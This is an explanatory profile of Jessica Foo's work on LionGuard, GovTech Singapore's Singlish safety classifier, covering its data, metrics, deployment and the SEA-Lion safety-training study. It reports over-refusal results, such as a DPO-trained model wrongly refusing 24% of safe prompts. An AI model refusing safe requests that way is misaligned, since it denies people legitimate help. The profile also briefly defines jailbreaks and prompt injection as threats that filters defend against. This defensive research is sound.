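# Jessica Foo on LionGuard and localized safety for language models in the Singapore government

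## Who Jessica Foo is and the problem she works on

Jessica Foo works on responsible AI at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. She and her colleague Shaun Khoo built LionGuard, a filter that detects unsafe text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Her later papers cover testing government chatbots before the public uses them and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running code, searching the web or changing files.

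Her team, Responsible AI, belongs to a GovTech department called the AI Practice. GovTech described the team's work in a job advertisement, *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)*, as defining, measuring and mitigating problems of responsible AI. In a November 2025 explainer, *What is Responsible AI?*, GovTech wrote that Foo "leads Responsible AI". On the *Work Experience* page of his website, Khoo gives his post as technical co-lead and says he oversees three data scientists. Elsewhere on the site he calls himself the team's technical lead and assistant head of the department. Foo may head the team while Khoo leads its technical work, but this is an inference from their titles.

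### Language models and the filters around them

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and then generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers usually train their LLMs to refuse harmful requests. Foo and Khoo (2025) point out in *LionGuard* that an LLM without this training will readily go along with hateful messages, and that users can get round the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat it.

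So engineers add guardrails, which are filters, separate from the LLM, that check what goes in or what comes out. A moderation classifier is a guardrail that scores how likely a text is to be unsafe, and the application blocks anything above a chosen score. The distinction is useful because GovTech runs LionGuard alongside guardrails with other jobs, such as catching off-topic questions, although *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on LionGuard's successor, treats "guardrail" and "moderation classifier" as synonyms. Developers can also run a moderation classifier outside live traffic, over thousands of an LLM's replies, to measure how often they are unsafe.

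LionGuard works in two steps. First, an embedding model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A much simpler classifier then turns those numbers into a score. The embedding is the classifier's only input, so if it doesn't capture the local meaning of a slur, the classifier will score the slur as harmless.

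### Why a filter can miss a local slur

Singlish takes words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil, often within one sentence. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example "chionging", which combines a Chinese word for rushing with the English ending "-ing". A reader unfamiliar with Singlish would not understand the word, even if most of the sentence around it were plain English.

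Safety filters can miss local slurs such as "ceca", which has become a slur for Indian nationals on Singaporean forums. It comes from the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a trade agreement between Singapore and India that has drawn much public criticism. In American English, "ceca" is the plural of "cecum", a part of the gut, so a filter that learned about insults from American text would have no basis for flagging it.

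Adding the word to a blocklist would not fix this, because people also use it to write about the agreement itself. Telling a complaint about trade policy from abuse of a neighbour requires a classifier trained on examples of the word in use.

Foo and Khoo cite gaps like these to argue for localization, which means fitting a safety tool to the language, slang, law and norms of one place. The most widely used classifiers when they wrote were OpenAI's Moderation API, the Perspective API from Google's unit Jigsaw, and Meta's Llama Guard. Their makers had been adding languages, but in Foo and Khoo's view nobody had tested them rigorously on low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. Foo and Khoo looked at a few comments that these three filters had misclassified and found that LionGuard had interpreted the local slang correctly. The other filters seemed to do better when the offensive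 words were ordinary English. These few examples illustrate how the filters fail but give little evidence of how often they do.

Besides slang, Foo and Khoo considered Singapore's own codes for internet content and online safety when they drew up their safety taxonomy, the list of harm categories that the filter uses. They also cite a 2022 study of Singaporean Reddit by Yun Yu Chong and Haewoon Kwak to support the point that the triggers of toxic exchanges differ strikingly between Western and Eastern settings.

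Foo and Khoo write that Western-centred language models are unlikely to understand such vocabulary unless somebody has trained or instructed them to. They relied on that exception themselves when they had commercial LLMs label their training data, using a prompt that explained Singlish slang. So a general LLM with the right instructions could already do much of the job in 2024, and the case for a separate local classifier rests partly on speed and cost. Foo and Khoo also acknowledge that a filter trained on harmful content from Singapore may not work well elsewhere.

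### How to score a filter

Foo's work repeatedly uses four measures to compare local filters with general ones. Two of them are precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags.

In a hypothetical set of ten comments, four are unsafe. A classifier scores the unsafe comments 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.30. It scores two of the safe comments 0.70 and 0.52, and the other four below 0.20. The filter flags comments that score above a threshold, so the choice of threshold determines which ones it flags.

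| Threshold | Flagged | Unsafe among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low when either one is low. A filter with perfect precision and a recall of 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.02, whereas an ordinary average would give about 0.5. But different mixes of errors can produce the same F1. The filter in the table has the same F1 at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, though at 0.8 it flags no safe comments and misses half the unsafe ones, while at 0.5 it catches three out of four unsafe comments and raises two false alarms.

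PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. One common way to compute it is to lower the threshold gradually, record the precision each time another unsafe comment is flagged, and average those values. Here they are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. A classifier that scored comments at random would get about 0.40 on a large set with this mix, because 40% of the comments are unsafe. The random score falls when a smaller share of comments is unsafe, so PR-AUC figures from different datasets can't be compared directly.

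Foo and Khoo chose PR-AUC since only about 6% of the comments in their data were unsafe. Plain accuracy would be useless because a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 94% of the time.

An engineer still has to pick a threshold, which brings back the trade-off. Foo and Khoo report that at a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard had a recall of 0.81, meaning it caught 81 of every 100 unsafe comments, while OpenAI's Moderation API caught 56. LionGuard's precision was lower, at 0.63 against 0.74, so 37 of every 100 comments it flagged were harmless, compared with 26 for OpenAI's. LionGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, comes to about 0.71, and OpenAI's to about 0.64. However, a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both systems, so some of the gap may come from how each one scales its scores.

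### Her papers and her part in each

Foo is first author on two of her five papers in this line of work. One is LionGuard, for which she and Khoo share equal credit in both the July 2024 preprint and the January 2025 version for the industry track of a computational linguistics conference. The other is *Know Or Not* (2025), which is about whether a chatbot declines to answer when its documents do not contain the answer. Foo shares equal credit for that paper with Pradyumna Shyama Prasad of the National University of Singapore, and Khoo is the third author.

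She is also joint first author of *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for AI agents. Her name comes second, but she shares equal credit with Khoo, the other GovTech author. She is the last of six authors on *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which covers safety tests for whole chatbots and has three joint first authors. Other people wrote *LionGuard 2*.

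The fifth paper, *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), tests the main alternative to a filter, which is to change the LLM itself. The team took SEA-Lion, an open model for Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training, and trained it further on prompts made from the Singlish comments that Foo and Khoo had collected. They used LionGuard to judge the results. Isaac Lim is first and corresponding author, and Foo is again the last of six. Her most visible contributions are the data and LionGuard, both of which she had already made with Khoo.

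Training on examples of good replies raised the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused from 9.3% to 98.5%. The team then compared two methods for further training. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single replies labeled good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and the team had such pairs only for unsafe prompts. After KTO, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly refused 1.0% of safe ones. After DPO, it wrongly refused 24% of safe prompts, because training only on prompts it should refuse taught it to refuse safe ones too. When Lim and colleagues restricted KTO to unsafe prompts as well, wrong refusals rose to 30.6%.

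The toxicity figures are harder to interpret. LionGuard rated 8.7% of the KTO-trained model's replies to unsafe prompts as toxic, but the team's refusal check counted 99.6% of the same replies as refusals, so nearly all the replies rated toxic must also have been counted as refusals. Perhaps the refusals repeated the offensive words, or the refusal check was too generous. Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, which is close to the refusal rate, but by LionGuard's ratings toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of about 83%. That is still a large effect, but LionGuard was trained on the same collection of comments as the model, so any errors in the labels would affect both.

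### What she argues in public

In November 2025, Foo appeared with two colleagues on *Reinventing Work with Agentic AI*, an episode of GovTech's podcast, and named six principles of responsible AI: safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability and transparency. GovTech's explainer has almost the same list, with "security and privacy" in place of privacy. In it, GovTech defines robustness as performing reliably and as intended, and explainability as letting the people affected understand a decision. GovTech also quotes Foo rightly correcting herself on what the principles achieve: if systems follow them, "we are guaranteed, or rather, we are more assured" that the use is responsible. Her research is mostly about safety and robustness, where a team can count failures. In the same article, GovTech matches its tools to the principles but assigns none to explainability or transparency.

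She called policy officers, the civil servants responsible for a policy, the first line of defence. This makes sense, since they probably know better than a programmer how a wrong answer about pensions or visas would harm someone. But GovTech wrote its *Responsible AI Playbook* for application developers in government, and it is not obvious how an officer without technical training would spot a weak filter.

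Foo also argued for tools that all agencies share. An agency that runs one small chatbot could hardly keep its own collection of attacks and filters up to date. GovTech offers two shared tools, Litmus for safety tests before release and Sentinel for guardrails while an application is running.

She argues for building such tools inside government because commercial providers may have no incentive to write the tests that Singapore needs. LionGuard, a filter for the slang of a country with about six million people, is the natural example. Her claim about incentives is plausible but hard to check. It may also stop being true, because the large providers keep widening their language coverage and may close on their own a gap that was worth filling in 2024.

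Finally, she values academic publication as a way to get criticism. LionGuard went through anonymous review, and its central claim became narrower between the two versions. In 2024 Foo and Khoo offered their method for any low-resource language, but in the conference version they offer it for low-resource English creoles, a much smaller group and closer to what they had tested. Whether a reviewer asked for the change is unknown. Of the other papers, *Measuring What Matters* passed review for a workshop at a machine learning conference, while Khoo lists *Safe at the Margins* and *Know Or Not* as preprints under review.

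## Building LionGuard and putting it in service

A Singlish safety classifier needs thousands of Singlish comments already labelled safe or unsafe to learn from. Foo and Khoo built their own dataset by gathering comments from public forums, defining the harms they cared about, and having commercial LLMs apply the labels. They then trained a small classifier on this dataset.

### Where the comments came from

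They collected about 8.9 million comments from all threads between 2020 and 2023 on three Singapore subreddits and on Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a HardwareZone forum with a reputation for misogyny and xenophobia. They found that few of the comments were unsafe, partly because most topics were harmless and partly because moderators often delete the worst posts. With a purely random sample, most of the labelling effort would have gone to harmless comments.

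Foo and Khoo drew up a list of slurs, vulgar words and controversial topics, and took entire threads that matched it. This yielded about 400,000 comments, according to their 2024 preprint. They randomly drew 69,000 of these and added another 69,000 from the remaining comments for variety, for a total of 138,000.

Whole threads are a better source than matching comments alone, because people can reply offensively to an offensive post without repeating its words. The list also includes ordinary words such as "foreign" and "vape", which probably brought in many harmless discussions. After this selection, only 8,375 comments were labeled unsafe. Some kinds of harm are rare in the data, with 101 examples of harassment and 82 of self-harm.

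Foo and Khoo used 70% of the data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They kept each thread within one of the three parts; otherwise, the classifier might have done well on the test by recognizing arguments from its training data.

### Seven kinds of harm

Foo and Khoo based their taxonomy on the categories of the three commercial filters, which they adjusted to Singapore's codes. Staying close to those categories also let them compare the filters on each type of harm.

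| LionGuard | What it covers | OpenAI | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Hate based on race, religion, nationality and similar traits | Hate | Identity attack | Violence and hate |
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Harassment | Insult | None |
| Public harm | Encouraging harmful public acts, vice or organized crime | None | None | Three crime categories |
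| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Self-harm | None | Self-harm |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | Sexual | None | Sexual |
| Toxic | Rude, disrespectful or profane language, including slurs | None | Toxicity, profanity | None |
| Violent | Depicting death, violence or injury | Violence | Threat | Violence and hate |

The toxic category is much broader than the others, and 87% of the unsafe comments fall into it. LionGuard's overall "unsafe" score therefore mostly measures rudeness and slurs. The violent category covers depictions of violence as well as threats, and Foo and Khoo gave their labelling LLMs a plain account of a knife attack as one example. LionGuard could therefore flag a message from a member of the public describing a crime to a government chatbot.

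### Labelling the comments with LLMs

Foo and Khoo used LLMs to label the data partly because of cost. To check a sample, they hired three crowd workers per text and paid each 20 Singapore cents. At that rate, paying workers to label the whole dataset would have cost about S$83,000. Judging by the prices they report for one sample text, three LLMs could label everything for roughly US$1,900. They also argue that people disagree too much about what is toxic for crowd labels to be consistent.

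Their prompt combined three techniques. They gave the LLMs context, including a glossary of 15 slang terms. They added seven Singlish comments with the correct categories. They also told the LLMs to go through the seven categories one by one, answering yes or no and giving a reason each time. The full prompt did better than any version that left out one of the three.

Foo and Khoo also used the prompt to settle some difficult questions of judgement. One of its seven examples is a complaint that Indian nationals succeed in Singapore only because of unfair hiring. They marked it as hateful, though someone else might have called it a crude opinion about labour policy. All seven examples are unsafe, so the prompt gave the LLMs no example of a harmless comment with rough slang. It also told them to be "liberal" and to label a comment as toxic if there was a 50% chance that it was.

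To check the labels, the team labelled 200 comments itself, choosing ones that an LLM would probably get wrong. Of these, 143 were unsafe. Foo and Khoo tested four LLMs on them: GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta.

Llama 2 caught every unsafe comment, but its precision was only 0.73 because it flagged about 196 of the 200 comments. Labelling every comment unsafe would have given a precision of 0.715. In one harmless comment about carrying po chai pills, a stomach remedy, on trips, Llama 2 classified the pills as a possible sexual enhancement drug and "ya loh", a phrase of agreement, as mild profanity. Changing the prompt did not fix this, so Foo and Khoo dropped Llama 2. Claude 2.0 had a precision of 0.967, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 were both at about 0.83.

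Foo and Khoo then had to decide how to combine the labels from the three remaining LLMs. Under majority vote, a comment is unsafe if at least two LLMs label it unsafe. Under consensus, all three must agree. Consensus had a higher F1 (0.983 against 0.916) but a lower agreement rate (61% against 83%). They chose consensus because they were building a dataset from scratch and cared most about correct labels.

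These F1 scores count only comments on which the LLMs agreed, which for consensus is about 122 of the 200. The consensus F1 of 0.983 means roughly three mistakes on those comments. It leaves out the 78 that split the LLMs, which were presumably the hardest. The result therefore shows that the labels are usually right when all three LLMs agree, but not that consensus would label a given comment better than a majority would. Foo and Khoo also used the same 200 comments to choose the prompt, the LLMs and the voting rule, which would make 0.983 somewhat optimistic.

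The 83% is harder to explain. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so every comment should have received a label. Perhaps Foo and Khoo set aside comments with exactly one unsafe vote, but they don't say whether they did.

Consensus is still a sensible choice for training data. With 138,000 comments, Foo and Khoo could discard some, and wrong labels do more damage than missing ones when so few examples are unsafe. Consensus also offsets the instruction to be liberal, since one cautious LLM can't get a comment labelled unsafe by itself. After Foo and Khoo removed the disagreements, 99,597 comments remained for the overall classifier, or 72% of the total. As a result, the classifier was trained almost entirely on clear cases, although a filter in service also has to handle unclear ones.

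### A general embedding and a simple classifier

Foo and Khoo thought the choice of embedding model might matter, so they compared several. HateBERT was trained on abusive Reddit comments, and SingBERT on Singlish and its Malaysian relative, Manglish. BGE Large, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was a general model with no special training on either kind of text.

With the same simple classifier on top, BGE Large reached a PR-AUC of 0.819, while SingBERT reached 0.194 and HateBERT 0.083. HateBERT's score is about what random scoring would get.

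Foo and Khoo suggest that BGE Large performed best because of its size and training. But BERT Large is slightly bigger and scored 0.183, and BGE Small, from the same family as BGE Large, scored 0.171. Neither size nor training alone explains the gap, although the combination might. It is also strange that a model built for hate speech was useless for detecting it. The team may have extracted the embeddings in a way that didn't suit the other models, so these results are weak evidence that local embeddings are worse in general.

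For the classifier on top, they chose ridge regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights *w* that minimize

Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + α‖*w*‖²

where *x* is a comment's embedding and *y* its label. The first term penalizes wrong scores. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps the classifier from leaning too heavily on quirks of the training comments. Foo and Khoo set α to 1 and did no further tuning.

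Two classifiers more complex than ridge regression did slightly worse, even though Foo and Khoo tuned both. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.816, a difference too small to mean much. A small neural network scored 0.792 and fell much further behind on the rare categories, scoring 0.286 on self-harm against 0.507 for ridge regression. This is expected with only a few dozen positive examples, because a more flexible model can memorize them instead of learning a pattern.

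They also tried to teach the embedding models more Singlish by hiding some of the words in another 500,000 forum comments and training the models to fill them in. This took about three days on two graphics processors. HateBERT improved to 0.187, but BGE Large fell from 0.819 to 0.794. The final LionGuard therefore uses BGE Large unmodified, and all its Singapore-specific training is in the weights of the ridge classifiers.

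Foo and Khoo trained eight of these classifiers, one for "unsafe" overall and one for each category. They trained each category's classifier on every comment where the LLMs agreed about that category, even if the LLMs disagreed about other categories. This kept many of the scarce positive examples, since the LLMs agreed on more than 96% of the labels in every category except toxic.

### What it costs to run

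Foo and Khoo compared LionGuard's speed and price with those of the three labelling LLMs on one sample text. The table shows their prices scaled up to a million texts.

| System | US dollars per million texts | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 180 | 2.46 |
| LionGuard, on an ordinary processor | 390 | 2.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,920 | 2.51 |
| Claude 2.0 | 11,730 | 3.76 |

They report that LionGuard is 97% cheaper than the three LLMs together and 38% faster than the slowest, Claude 2.0. Both figures are correct, but an agency that wanted an LLM as a filter could use just one. PaLM 2 cost less than half as much as LionGuard and took only 0.12 seconds longer, though LionGuard was clearly cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.0.

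GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), a guide for developers, describes OpenAI's rival moderation service as free and fast, so the case for LionGuard has to rest on accuracy and control of the data. In its *Overview of Guardrails*, GovTech warns developers that using an outside service means sending data to a third party. A team can download LionGuard and run it on its own machines.

### One filter among several

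GovTech runs LionGuard alongside the off-topic filter and a filter for prompt injection, in which a user hides instructions in a message to take control of the LLM. Foo and Khoo call this layering a Swiss cheese model. Each filter has holes, like a slice of the cheese, but a harmful message gets through only if the holes line up.

In the *Responsible AI Playbook*, GovTech advises teams that can stack filters to favour precision in each one and let the stack raise recall. If two filters each catch 70% of abusive messages and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, and catch 91%. If each also blocks 2% of harmless messages, the pair blocks nearly 4%, which is why each filter needs high precision.

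The gain from stacking filters depends on their making different mistakes. Two general filters that weren't trained on a Singlish slur will both miss it, which is a good argument for adding a local one. A prompt injection filter covers a different risk, so stacking it with LionGuard protects against more kinds of risk but adds little protection against slurs and other abuse.

GovTech sets out three criteria for a good guardrail in the playbook:

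- It should perform well, fit the local context and be fast. Local context includes the business as well as the country, because an acronym can mean different things in different industries.
- It should work with any LLM, so that a team can replace the LLM or the filter without rebuilding the other.
- It should be actionable and configurable. With a score from 0 to 1, for example, an application could log a message below 0.34, warn the user up to 0.66 and block anything higher. GovTech suggests favouring recall in healthcare and precision in customer service.

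LionGuard fits the second criterion well because it reads only text and has no connection to the LLM. Its speed is less clearly adequate, since a 2.34-second wait is noticeable in a chat, though better hardware would presumably shorten it. Its raw scores are not probabilities, so users need help choosing thresholds.

In its playbook, GovTech wrongly reasons that if a guardrail detects indecent language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. Accuracy also counts harmless messages, so a filter that blocked nothing could come close to 95% accuracy if most messages were harmless. A minimum level of safety would have to be based on recall, measured on the kind of messages the system receives.

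### Sentinel's single endpoint

With Sentinel, agencies don't have to install these filters separately. An application sends one request with the text and the names of the filters to run, and Sentinel returns all the results. In GovTech's sample request, the text is "repeat water non-stop". LionGuard returns zero for every category, the off-topic filter returns 0.29, and PromptGuard, a small model that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, returns 0.98. The message contains no offensive words, so a toxicity filter alone would have let it through.

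LionGuard's zeros look like yes-or-no labels, while the other two filters return decimals. If they are, an agency using that version could not follow GovTech's recommendation to grade its response to LionGuard's results by logging, warning or blocking.

GovTech trained the off-topic filter itself. The filter compares a user's message with the system prompt, the standing instructions that define the LLM's task, so an agency doesn't have to list every forbidden subject. GovTech had found that using a general classifier to judge whether a question was relevant blocked too many valid ones. Planned additions at this early stage included a direct link to Cloak, GovTech's service for detecting names, addresses and other personal data, and a check for replies that reveal the system prompt.

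In December 2024, Sentinel was in closed beta for public officers, and GovTech warned against connecting it to production systems. A full service was due in 2025. In May 2025, GovTech's *Sentinel* (2025) still labelled it a "proof of concept", though GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* (2025) already described a shared cloud service for many agencies. By November, GovTech was telling agencies to apply Sentinel's guardrails before going live. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026) describes AI Guardian as a suite made up of Sentinel and the testing service Litmus.

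Agencies can also get the filters without asking for them. According to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, the government's PlatformAI offers access to approved commercial LLMs with Sentinel's guardrails built in. This may matter more than any gain in accuracy, because a small team is unlikely to look for a Singlish filter. LionGuard 2 has since replaced the original LionGuard and is in use on AI Guardian, according to GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. *LionGuard 2* describes the same basic design, a small classifier on top of a multilingual embedding model.

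### Changing the model itself

A filter can block a bad reply, but the LLM will write another one the next time somebody asks. Foo and Khoo also saw LionGuard as a first step towards safety training, because a team needs a way to find unsafe text before it can train a model to avoid it. *Safe at the Margins* tested this approach with SEA-Lion.

Lim and colleagues made prompts by placing the forum comments in 21 templates, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For unsafe comments, they had GPT-4o write a refusal as the good reply and used SEA-Lion's original reply as the bad one. For safe comments, SEA-Lion's original reply was the good one. They trained on 25,000 examples and tested on another 25,000, both split evenly between safe and unsafe prompts.

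The team used LionGuard to check the templates as well as to score the final replies. They stopped pairing ten of the templates with safe comments because even these combinations too often drew harmful replies from SEA-Lion. The team did not use LionGuard to decide which replies counted as good or bad during training.

That last point may explain why refusals rose so much more than toxicity fell. LionGuard rated only about half of the original SEA-Lion's replies to unsafe test prompts as toxic. If the training prompts were similar, about half the "bad" replies were not toxic by LionGuard's standard and differed from the good ones in that they weren't refusals. The templates may also have increased refusals. Ten of them appeared only with unsafe comments, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw one of those templates, whatever the comment said.

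Which method looks best also depends on the measure. KTO without the earlier training on good replies reduced toxicity to 5.5%, compared with 8.7% for the combined method, but the model refused only 76.5% of unsafe prompts. DPO without that earlier training was unusable because the model refused 69.4% of safe prompts.

Lim and colleagues also proposed a correction to KTO. KTO gives each reply a reward *r*, the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began, and subtracts *z*, a measure of how far the model has drifted from the original. It then applies an S-shaped curve to the difference, and the slope at that point determines how strongly the reply changes the model. With a reward of 10, the slope is about 0.007 when the drift is 5 and 0.25 when the drift is 10, so the reply has nearly 40 times as strong an effect on the model that has drifted further. The corrected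 version, KTO-S, adds *z* instead of subtracting it when the reward is positive, which moves both cases to the flat end of the curve. Training became steadier, but in the combined method wrong refusals rose from 1.0% to 4.1%.

The best evidence that the training worked comes from a test that didn't use LionGuard. Lim and colleagues used a different classifier to score replies to ToxiGen, an English dataset of statements about 13 minority groups. The share of toxic replies fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. The drop was smaller than in Singlish, but neither LionGuard's labels nor the templates can explain it.

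The training lowered the model's average score across six general tests by 2.9%, which Lim and colleagues call negligible. Nearly all of the loss came from a test of how well the model follows instructions, where the score dropped 9%, from 78.7 to 71.5. KTO alone caused no such drop, so the training on good replies is the likely cause. The drop is not trivial for a government chatbot that has to follow detailed instructions about what it may discuss.

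GovTech has released the safety-trained SEA-Lion for download. An agency that uses a commercial LLM through PlatformAI can't retrain the model this way. A team that moves to a newer open model would have to repeat the training but could keep the same filter.

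## How well LionGuard works and what its successor showed

In their main test, Foo and Khoo ran LionGuard and three widely used filters on comments held back from training. LionGuard reached a PR-AUC of 0.819 at telling unsafe comments from safe ones. OpenAI's Moderation API reached 0.675, Perspective 0.588 and Llama Guard 0.459. Random scoring would get about 0.08.

The abstract gives LionGuard's lead as at least 14% on this task and up to 51% on single categories. Both figures are differences in points. The first is 0.819 minus 0.675, a relative gain of 21%. The second comes from the violent category, where LionGuard scored 0.514 and Llama Guard 0.005. OpenAI's filter scored 0.137 there, so LionGuard led its best competitor by 38 points in that category, compared with only 2 points on self-harm.

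### Whose judgement the test measured

The same three LLMs, given the same prompt, produced both the training labels and the test labels. LionGuard was trained on tens of thousands of labels made this way, while the other systems used their own makers' definitions of harm. The result therefore shows that LionGuard reproduces the LLMs' judgement of Singlish better than the others do. It doesn't show whether LionGuard also matches people's judgement better.

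Foo and Khoo checked the LLM labels against human ones. TicTag, a Singapore annotation company, had 95 residents label 11,997 of the comments, with three people labeling each one. All three agreed on safe or unsafe for only 52.9% of the comments, compared with the 25% expected if they had answered at random. Human and LLM labels matched 94.1% of the time, but only among the 3,332 comments (28%) on which all three people agreed with each other and all three LLMs did too.

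High agreement is also easy to reach here, because about 92% of the comments the LLMs agreed on were safe. A separate agreement figure for the unsafe comments would have been more informative.

Of the 95 labellers, 89% were Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian, although Foo and Khoo describe them as reflecting Singapore's population. In the 2020 census, about 74% of residents were Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian. Only about three labellers were Indian, which is very few for a dataset with so many slurs against Indians. Nearly half the labellers were under 25. The human labels served only as a check, so none of this affected LionGuard's training, but it makes the check weaker.

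### A near tie on text from an LLM

A guardrail also has to classify LLM output, which may look quite different from forum comments. Foo and Khoo told Meta's Llama 3 to reply to 48,970 comments, agreeing with each commenter in the same tone. They picked 100 replies that LionGuard had flagged and 100 that it had not, and their team labelled all 200 by hand.

On these replies, LionGuard had a PR-AUC of 0.60, OpenAI's filter 0.62, Llama Guard 0.54 and Perspective 0.48. The sample had only 50 unsafe replies, so a gap of 0.02 is far too small to rank LionGuard against OpenAI's filter, but LionGuard no longer had its 14-point lead.

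LionGuard had flagged 100 of the 200 replies in the sample, but only 50 of the 200 were unsafe, so at least half of its flags were false alarms. Choosing the sample by LionGuard's predictions makes the comparison hard to interpret, because it brought in many of LionGuard's false alarms but few of the unsafe replies it missed.

### Turning scores into decisions

LionGuard's raw scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so developers cannot read them as probabilities. Calibration is meant to fix this, so that about 30% of comments with a score of 0.3 are unsafe.

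Foo and Khoo tried two ways to turn the classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that can only go up. They compared the two by Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For the overall classifier, isotonic regression scored 0.0683 and Platt scaling 0.0687. If the test data had the same mix of safe and unsafe comments as the comments the LLMs agreed on, giving every comment the same 8.4% chance of being unsafe would score about 0.077, which makes the gain surprisingly small for a classifier that ranks comments so well.

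In every category except toxic, unsafe examples were so rare that calibration squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range. Foo and Khoo instead offered developers three thresholds for each category. The lowest maximizes F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The middle one maximizes F1 itself, and the highest maximizes F0.5, which favours precision. These are the options for toxic comments:

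| Option | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | -0.089 | 0.585 | 0.861 |
| Middle | 0.136 | 0.789 | 0.721 |
| Higher | 0.327 | 0.897 | 0.586 |

This is a sensible way to serve both cautious and relaxed applications. A developer who instead guessed that 0.5 was the natural cut-off would have been stricter than the strictest option and missed over 40% of toxic comments.

### The rare categories

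For self-harm, all three options use the same threshold, which has a precision of 0.009 and a recall of 0.063. Those figures would fit a test set with 16 self-harm comments if the classifier flagged about 110 comments and only one of them was about self-harm. An agency could not have relied on it to detect messages about suicide.

The F1 there is 0.016, which is hard to reconcile with the reported PR-AUC of 0.507. If F1 never exceeds *F*, then precision at recall *r* can be at most *Fr*/(2*r* − *F*). When *F* is 0.016, this limit is about 0.008 along most of the curve. Even with perfect precision at the lowest recall values, the area under the curve is less than 0.02. The table repeats this calculation for each category, using the best F1 at any of the listed thresholds.

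| Category | Reported PR-AUC | Best F1 | Highest PR-AUC that F1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.480 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Harassment | 0.413 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Public harm | 0.491 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Self-harm | 0.507 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sexual | 0.485 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Toxic | 0.827 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Violent | 0.514 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Five of the seven reported areas under the curve are too high to fit the results at the thresholds. Foo and Khoo may have used different data for the two sets of results, or joined the points on the curve in a way that inflates the area.

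Another possibility is that they scored some category classifiers against the overall "unsafe" label. HateBERT, the embedding model that did no better than chance, gets 0.06 to 0.08 in every rare category, where chance level should be below 0.01. Those scores are close to the share of all comments that were unsafe for any reason, about 6%. Llama Guard's 0.005 on violence does not fit that pattern, so the 51-point gap may compare two figures calculated in different ways, though the published numbers are not enough to tell. The overall score of 0.819 doesn't have this problem, so it is safer to quote.

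### LionGuard 2

Leanne Tan and Gabriel Chua of GovTech built the successor with Ziyu Ge and Roy Ka-Wei Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Foo did not co-write *LionGuard 2*, but the team reused the forum comments that she and Khoo had collected and took its taxonomy from *Measuring What Matters*, which she co-wrote. The "Foo" in the paper's "Foo and Ng" citation on Singlish is Linus Tze En Foo.

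The training set has 26,207 texts, about a quarter of the number of comments on which the first team's LLMs agreed. It contains 20,333 forum comments, 2,098 forum comments that an LLM rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The public texts include 924 Reddit posts from a collection about suicide, which should help with one of the rare categories. Three newer LLMs labelled everything, and the team kept only texts on which the LLMs agreed. The team chose these three from six candidates because their labels were closest to those of six human labellers.

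*LionGuard 2* again puts a small classifier on top of an unmodified embedding model, this time one from OpenAI that turns each text into 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a neural network that takes about a minute to train on an ordinary processor. It has one output for safe or unsafe and others for six categories: hateful, sexual, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct.

Four of the categories have two levels of severity. For these, the network gives the probability that the text reaches at least level 1, such as a discriminatory remark, and the probability that it reaches level 2, such as hate speech. The second probability can't exceed the first. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 would mean a 50% chance of level 1 only and a 30% chance of level 2. An application could warn a user at level 1 and block at level 2. However, the team reports level 2 scores on hate and self-harm for several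 rival filters but not for its own, so there is little evidence of how well the feature works on severe content in these categories, where it would be most useful.

### RabakBench

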